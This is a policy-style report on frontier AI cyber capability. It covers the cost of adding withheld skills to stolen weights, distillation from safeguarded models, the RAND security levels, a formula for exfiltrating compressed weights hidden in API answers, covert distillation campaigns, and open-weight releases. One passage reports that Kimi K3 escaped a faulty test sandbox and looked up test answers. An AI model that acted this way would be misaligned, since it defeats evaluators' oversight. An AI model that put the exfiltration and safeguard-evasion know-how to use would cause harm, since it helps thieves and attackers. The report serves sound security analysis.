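Knowing how much of an agent's ability comes from pretraining helps in estimating how much effort it would take to add the missing skill. Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that led to a good result, so the model must already produce that behaviour occasionally. If a base model can do a task once in a hundred tries, training may only need to make the successful approach more common.

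Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this idea on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in *k* attempts. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that the training had made models better at finding answers they could already reach, without extending what they could do.

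Many attempts can make up for a low success rate. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can recognise success. An attacker can test many exploits automatically and keep one that works. In biology, checking an answer may take a laboratory, so an attacker with a hundred answers may not know which one is right.

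Reinforcement learning may mostly uncover existing ability when training is short, but add new ability when training is long. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained models for much longer, and on more varied tasks, than the models Yue and colleagues studied. The *ProRL* models solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed on every attempt. A leading developer trains for much longer than most academic groups can afford, so Yue and colleagues' result probably understates how much ability reinforcement learning adds to a commercial model.

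### From short tasks to long ones

In agentic work, a modest improvement in the reliability of each step can make a model much more likely to finish a task. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about 0.5 percent. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task about 61 percent of the time, over a hundred times as often.

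The less reliable model would need about 194 attempts, on average, to succeed once. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, and 194 runs at that price would cost about $33,000. An attacker who can afford the computing can therefore use repetition in place of training. Repetition works less well against a real company, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders. The calculation also exaggerates how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes.

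The arithmetic suggests that training on short tasks should help with long ones, because it makes each step more reliable. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence for this in mathematics. The researchers chained simple school problems together so that each answer fed into the next, and gradually lengthened the chains during training. The model was rewarded only for the final result. Afterwards it also did better on harder competition problems that it had not practised, with about twice the accuracy in the best case.

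Mathematics problems do not involve a changing environment or hours of accumulated notes, so the result may not transfer to hacking. Opus 5 could attack a network for dozens of steps without deliberate cyber training, which is indirect evidence that the result partly transfers. In an assessment printed in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, outside evaluators found the model especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plentiful feedback, but below expert level at research that required judgement. Much exploit development gives clear feedback, because each change to the program visibly works or fails.

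A developer who withholds cyber tasks but rewards a model for long, checkable programming work is likely to leave the model with much of the skill those tasks require. Removing the model's general programming skill would be a stronger limit, but customers buy the model for that skill.

### The price of adding the skill

Several groups have published what it cost to add reasoning or agentic skill to a model whose weights they already had. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In one version, trained without worked examples, accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $294,000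 for about 147,000 chip-hours.

DeepSeek had earlier estimated that the final training run of V3, the starting model, cost about $5.6 million, so adding the reasoning skill cost about 5 percent as much. Both figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of owning the hardware, so they are a poor guide to a newcomer's total spending. The ratio is more useful because it shows that someone who obtains a good base model avoids most of the computing bill.

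R1 answers questions and does not act through tools, so DeepSWE is a closer comparison for agentic skill. The research project Agentica and the computing company Together AI (2025) built it by training the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 programming tasks. In each task the model worked inside a software project, reading files, running commands and testing its changes. Training took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, or 9,216 chip-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, rose from 23 to 42 percent, and reached 59 percent when the system could choose among several attempts.

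Training a model to imitate a stronger one takes even less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned another Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a stronger Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the model then scored higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

| Training | Chip-hours | Approximate computing cost |
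|---|---|---|
| s1: imitating 1,000 worked answers | 7 | $21 |
| DeepSWE: reinforcement learning on software tasks | 9,216 | $28,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3: making the underlying model | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |

The first two costs are calculated at $3 per chip-hour, and DeepSeek calculated its own at $2. The Qwen models had already had some post-training, so neither s1 nor DeepSWE shows what it would cost to start from a base model.

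These prices suggest that adding a skill omitted from reinforcement learning costs much less than teaching a subject from scratch. An actor with $1 million could repeat DeepSWE's final run more than 30 times, but that run produced a model with only average programming ability by 2026 standards. Bringing a weak model up to the level of Mythos 5 would be harder. Even after OpenAI's own hostile training, gpt-oss fell short of o3, so the starting model probably matters more than the last stage of training.

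Tasks are the other large expense. Reinforcement learning needs problems at the right difficulty, working software environments and reliable scoring. DeepSWE could use tasks that other researchers had already built. Fewer tasks exist for attack skills, but researchers are publishing more benchmarks with automatic scoring. ExploitGym's 869 vulnerabilities include some in browsers and the core of the Linux operating system. Publishing such benchmarks helps outsiders check developers' claims, but it also makes practice cheaper for anyone with a model to train. An attacker would still have to keep the model from learning to cheat the scoring instead of doing the task, which is a common problem.

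A thief who took Opus 5's weights would start from a much better position than DeepSWE's developers did. The model already finds faults about as well as Mythos 5 and finishes about half of its Firefox exploits. Nobody outside Anthropic has measured what it would take to close the remaining gap. A guess of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand dollars in computing, the range from DeepSWE to DeepSeek-R1, would fit the published cases, but Opus 5 may be much larger and costlier to train than either model. The estimate also assumes that the thief has the people and tasks needed.

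### Learning from a safeguarded model

Someone who wants to give a model a missing skill can use distillation instead of practice, and the safeguards on a hosted model may not prevent it. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They asked a safeguarded frontier model only harmless questions on subjects close to the making and handling of hazardous chemicals, and fine-tuned open-weight models on the answers. They then measured how much the models had improved on that dangerous subject.

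The fine-tuned models closed about 40 percent of the gap between the original open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. For example, if the open-weight model scored 30 on a test and the unrestricted one scored 80, the fine-tuned model would score about 50. The gain grew with the amount of training data and the strength of the frontier model. Better frontier models may therefore help people improve weaker ones even if the frontier models' safeguards work as intended.

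A classifier has difficulty stopping this because no single request is dangerous. The developer could look for unusual patterns across many requests, or refuse a wider range of chemistry questions, which would make the model somewhat less useful to students and chemists. Anthropic already has classifiers aimed at distillation, and companies have reported large-scale copying ("The record of theft and copying").

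More encouragingly, the experiment left about 60 percent of the gap in place. It tested written answers about chemistry, so it cannot show whether the models would help someone succeed in a laboratory. It also did not test agentic skill. Training on recorded sessions of a strong agent doing ordinary programming might transfer some of that agent's persistence and debugging habits, much as s1 copied a style of reasoning, but the experiment is not evidence for that.

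Training on permitted subjects can teach a model much of a forbidden one. Kaunismaa and colleagues improved performance on hazardous chemistry by training on harmless chemistry, and Anthropic got better exploits from training on general programming. A developer who leaves out only the tasks or documents with an obviously dangerous purpose will therefore leave a smaller gap in the model's abilities than the list of omissions suggests. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtering held up well when the missing knowledge was specific and the permitted text was a poor substitute for it.

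### When reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining

The 5 percent ratio for DeepSeek-R1 dates from an early stage of this kind of training, and developers have since spent much more on it. When the American company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If other leading developers do the same, the last stage of training is no longer a small part of the cost of reproducing a whole frontier model.

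This change makes stealing the finished weights more attractive, because a thief gets all the practice along with the knowledge. Deployment restrictions therefore protect a more expensive asset. A copied *base* model becomes less useful by itself, because the holder would need to pay for the missing practice.

How well withholding training protects against misuse of stolen weights depends on which training the developer omits. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a developer spends $100 million on pretraining, $95 million on general reinforcement learning and $5 million on reinforcement learning for cyber tasks. If it omits only the cyber tasks, a thief needs to spend at most about $5 million to restore them, and less if the general training has already taught most of the skill. If it omits all reinforcement learning, the thief may need to spend up to $100 million, but the developer has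 no competitive product to sell.

More general reinforcement learning may even make the omitted skill easier to recover, since a capable agent learns a new kind of task from a better starting point. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Recovery would be harder if the most difficult attack skills turn out to need long, specialised practice that ordinary programming cannot replace. Opus 5's difficulty with the last steps of an exploit is the best evidence in Anthropic's results that some such skills exist.

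Even then, the protection may not last. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Two months later Opus 5 slightly exceeded Mythos Preview's average on ExploitBench, though it produced fewer full Firefox exploits. A developer that leaves out cyber practice should therefore expect its own and its competitors' general progress to fill part of the gap within months.

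## The record of theft and copying

The cost of retraining a stolen model matters only if someone can steal one. Weights can lose their safeguards in three ways, and theft is the only one that a developer does not choose. Few thefts have become public, so estimates of the risk rest largely on expert judgement. Companies report far more copying by distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers without obtaining the weights.

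### Five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, tampering with a supplier's products, bribing staff and breaking into a building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. RAND asked experts from government, the security industry and AI companies how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight methods were probably beyond the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

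RAND also defined five security levels. Each level should stop most attacks by the matching class of attacker and by anyone weaker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
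| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Few people with access, software that makes copying the weights difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

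Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its model weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy on a less protected machine.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens.

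Anthropic conceded that a determined state might obtain Mythos 5's biology skills, so it does not appear to claim SL5. That statement does not show whether it meets SL3 or SL4.

In April 2026 US senators asked nine companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies to notify the government of security threats, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In the letters, described in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights. They wanted answers by 20 May, but the companies do not appear to have published any.

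### How long a copy takes to move

RAND counted the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Davis Brown and colleagues tested how much of that advantage remains if the thief compresses the weights first. Companies compress models only in ways that let the models run quickly afterwards. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training.

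The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, repaired them and gave them exam questions in many subjects. The original models used 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits kept per weight | Reduction in size | Exam score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 56.5% |
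| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% | 70.5% |

Repairing the smaller model took 1 billion tokens of text, about one seven-thousandth of the amount used to pretrain it. At that ratio, a thief who stole a model that cost $100 million to pretrain would spend about $14,000 on computing to repair a compressed copy. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

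The larger model lost much more, perhaps because it received only 50 million tokens of repair training. The tests therefore do not fully support the paper's claim that thieves could compress weights by 16 to 100 times. The paper also reports a 160-fold reduction for a model with 70 billion weights, but that figure is based only on how far the compressed numbers differ from the originals, and nobody tested whether the model still worked. Exam questions are also weak evidence of agentic skill.

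Brown and colleagues then estimated how long the theft would take. In their scenario, the intruder has already reached the weights on a server that answers customers' requests. The company inspects everything that leaves, so the intruder hides pieces of the file in answers to accounts that it controls. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the file and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the amount of data each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the data that can carry hidden content. If the company has a chance p of noticing each day, the chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)ᵀ.

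The paper assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of one-tenth and a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. Its estimate for compression is 32 times, slightly beyond what the experiments tested. The formula then gives these results:

| What each account receives per day | Days without compression | Days with compression | Chance of success without compression | Chance of success with compression |
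|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 188 | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 | 4 | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 | 0.2 | 99.4% | almost 100% |

Compression hardly matters in the third case, because the thief would probably succeed without it. It matters most when the company already restricts how much data can leave. If the intruder in the second case controlled only 2,000 accounts, the theft would take 32 years without compression and about a year with it. The chance of success would rise from almost nothing to 69 percent.

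These percentages depend heavily on the assumed chance of detection, which is not based on measurements. The model also keeps that chance constant however active the intruder is, and it leaves out the risk that the company notices the computing needed for compression. Some of RAND's experts considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and harm legitimate use.

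Brown and colleagues tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a copy originated. The signature survived further training, but they did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark could help a company trace a stolen copy that turns up in public, but it would not stop the theft.

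### What the public record can show

By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The clear case was Meta's language model LLaMA. In early 2023 Meta was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within two weeks a copy was circulating online. The arguable case was a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. LLaMA leaked from people Meta had allowed to have it, so the case provides little evidence about whether an intruder could break into a well-guarded company. No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public since.

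Skilled intruders often remain hidden for years. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concluded that estimates based only on detected attacks would understate how often advanced ones happen. A company may also keep quiet about a theft it discovers.

The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that the risk is small, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that five developers each face the same yearly chance of theft for three years, and that one theft in five becomes public. If the yearly chance is 2 percent, the probability that no theft becomes public is 94 percent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, that probability is still 74 percent. Three years without a publicly known theft therefore hardly help to distinguish a small risk from one five times as large.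 If every theft became public, the two probabilities would be 74 and 21 percent, and the absence of known thefts would be much better evidence.

The public record is reasonable evidence that mass leaks of closed models are rare, but poor evidence about secret thefts by governments. People would quickly notice a leading closed model on a download site, as they noticed LLaMA. The developer could also recognise its own model, for example by typing a secret phrase that it had trained the model to respond to. But Banerjee, in a short informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen model because the diplomatic consequences would be serious.

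That weakens the case for limiting what a model learns in training as a protection against theft, since a government that steals a model can probably afford to add a missing skill.

### Who could run a stolen model

According to RAND, someone who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, assuming suitable hardware.

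The 1.8-trillion-weight model in the compression study would occupy 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need about 26 chips. Operators often compress models to a quarter of that size for ordinary use, and this one would then fit on a server with eight chips. At $3 per chip-hour, renting that server would cost about $24 an hour, which a criminal group could afford for a few weeks. However, a model that needs a lot of computation for each answer would take longer to do the same work.

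Attackers can also steal the computing power to run models. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* article, reports that criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that one case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. He did not suggest that the models were stolen, but the same servers could run stolen ones.

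Serving a stolen model to millions of customers would be much harder. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Other governments might not pay much for the weights either if open-weight models were only a few months behind. Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model before its release, especially one that speeds up AI research, or in removing a model's safeguards to misuse it.

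Most criminals have a cheaper option than stealing weights. LB.ua reports that underground markets sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, and that some sellers promise a free replacement if the company blocks the account. Buyers are still subject to the company's classifiers, so stealing weights is most attractive to someone who wants what the classifiers block or wants to hide the work from the developer.

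### Copying through the permitted interface

RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, because someone who copies a model's abilities may not need its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which violated its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions.

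Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter that Reuters saw. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that the exchanges targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning. Claude's customers pay for these general skills, so the requests would look ordinary.

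The figures work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on requests per set of login details, but spreading the requests over thousands of accounts gets around it.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They made the allegations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives the details for Z.AI. The table lists some of the allegations.

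| Company | Models it allegedly copied from | Skills it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agentic functions |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Versions of Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Versions of Claude and Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
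| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and switched routes when a provider blocked one.

### What is in dispute

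PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House memo in April "pure slander", but that was before the advisory and the Alibaba letter. The advisory does not independently confirm Anthropic's count for Alibaba, because the agencies date the copying they attribute to Alibaba to late 2025, months before the campaign in the letter.

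Some entries in the advisory are puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies might mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates might be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, so Moonshot had no need to get around OpenAI's account controls to use it.

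There is also disagreement about when distillation is wrong. In Senate testimony in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said distillation was "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics often distil other companies' models for research. Anthropic calls the method legitimate and widely used. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, distinguished distillation from large-scale covert copying of American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The accusation therefore depends on the fake accounts, the concealment and the broken terms of service.

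Nobody outside the companies knows how much the copying contributed. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, but their allegations against each company do not measure how much any model improved. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through ordinary access usually perform significantly worse than the originals. In the chemistry experiment described in "Models that were not trained on the risky skill", training on a model's answers closed less than half of the gap.

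The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek distilled. If they are right, the figure understates the cost of building such a model without a stronger one to copy, but it may be realistic for a company with access to one.

### Why both kinds of limit fail to stop it

Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, because the weights never leave the server. Deployment restrictions stop only the requests that a company recognises as dangerous or as part of a copying campaign. Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers against distillation, yet the agencies allege that Moonshot extracted significant data from it to train its Kimi-K3 model. Once the skill is in another company's model, the original restrictions no longer apply. Anthropic argues in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K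 fake accounts* that models built this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model they copied.

Limiting what a model learns in training protects somewhat better against copying, because a model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks. If a developer filters the biology of dangerous pathogens out of the training data, nobody can extract it from the model's answers. But a copier can still take the model's general reasoning and programming skill, then train its own model on the omitted material. For cyberattacks, it may not need that extra training, since Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits without deliberate practice. Distillation can therefore make it cheaper to build an equally skilled model elsewhere, which reduces the protection a developer gets from limiting its own.

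The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and a search for patterns across accounts, such as round-the-clock use without human pauses. Help Net Security reports that they also suggest giving suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or routing them to a weaker model without telling them. This would make the copied data less useful, but legitimate customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing why.

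## The record of open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. In 2026, several companies published the weights of models that could carry out cyberattacks. In one case, British and American government testers reported on the model only days before the public could download it.

### Kimi K3 before and after its weights came out

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's cyber skill and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

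Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model until then. Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

The institutes also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven.

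The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these comparisons. They reported that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. Anyone with an account could therefore have asked for the same help before the weights came out.

The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it contained a planted route for the attacker. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

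*Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the licence lets other companies run the model on their own computers. Before the release, Moonshot could have responded to the assessment by adding classifiers or closing accounts. Afterwards, those measures affected only people who kept using Moonshot's own service. The release removed few working safeguards, since the existing ones had not stopped the testers, but Moonshot lost the ability to impose better ones on all users later, which was its main loss.

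Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so running a compressed copy privately would take about ten H200 chips and cost about $30 an hour at the rental price assumed earlier. Someone who cannot run the hardware can pay a company that hosts the model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot also published tools for running AI agents at scale, so people who downloaded the model got some of the supporting software that someone who stole a model's weights would have to rebuild.

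### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that discovers a problem in a hosted model can withdraw it or change the controls around it for every customer at once. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access or withdraw the model. Copies can circulate on private systems that nobody monitors. AISI also says that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

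The loss matters most when testers discover something after the release. In August the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment with a faulty internet block and looked up the answers to the test. The company's founder, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the publicly available model lacked the necessary guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Moonshot could tighten the controls on its own service, but anyone running a separate copy would have to decide whether to do the same.

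A licence cannot replace those controls. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in the licence for a later Moonshot model. Companies that earn more than $20 million a year from offering the model as a service need a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. These conditions protect Moonshot's business. Even if the licence forbade cyberattacks, Moonshot could enforce it only against people it could identify and take to court.

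A developer can still change its mind before it publishes a model's weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for security work. After the two weeks, anyone could download GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence.

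### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI measures the lag between open and closed models by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. It tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks that each call for a particular cyber skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

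CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 had cyber skill similar to Opus 4.6's. It judged the model's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. Open models may therefore catch up sooner in cyber skill than in general ability, though two institutes' estimates for one model are too little evidence to be sure.

AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it used fewer networks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, the test also cannot show whether it lacks a particular cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimated them. It also cautions against applying the results to other fields. The lag in biology could be quite different, especially if some developers filter their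 training data.

Open models have a price advantage that the lag in months does not measure. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. An attacker could buy 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, and extra runs help only if some get past the point where the others stall.

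The lag also depends on the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 test in which the security company A Security gave models web applications with planted faults. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the faults in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every fault at least once across three runs. The result suggests that open models have caught up with widely sold closed ones at finding ordinary web faults. It does not measure how far open models are from the frontier, because the test included GPT-5.6 Sol but not the much stronger GPT-6 Astra or any Anthropic model.

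### What a few months of restriction buy

The release of GLM-5.3 tested how long a company can keep a dangerous skill scarce by restricting its own model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April because of its exploit skills. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had strong capabilities of the same kind.

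Their comparison used ExploitBench. The table shows the results reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) beside those in Anthropic's system cards for its later models. The settings may have differed slightly between reports.

| Model | Announced | Weights | Complete exploits in 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 56 |
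| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Closed | 132 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Open | 50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Closed | 222 |

GLM-5.3 came within six exploits of Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had a model that succeeded more than twice as often, and a month later one that succeeded more than four times as often. Restricting Mythos Preview did not keep its level of skill scarce for long, but the newest skill was still available only through a hosted service.

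ExploitBench may exaggerate how close the two models are. On another Anthropic test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in only 4 of 100 tasks, although GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown faults, and in one session it combined several in a browser's JavaScript engine into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers are specialists, so the session shows what a skilled attacker could do with the model but is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

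Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Someone with GLM-5.3 can't exploit those vulnerabilities once software makers have fixed them and users have installed the fixes. Because that work comes after discovery, the number of vulnerabilities found overstates how much safer the software became within five months.

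There may again be little time before open models match the next generation of closed ones. If they stay four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed models' cyber skill. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score suggests that they can, at least on that test. In December AISI said it saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber skill would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the NCSC, the British cyber security agency, responded to the same tests by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

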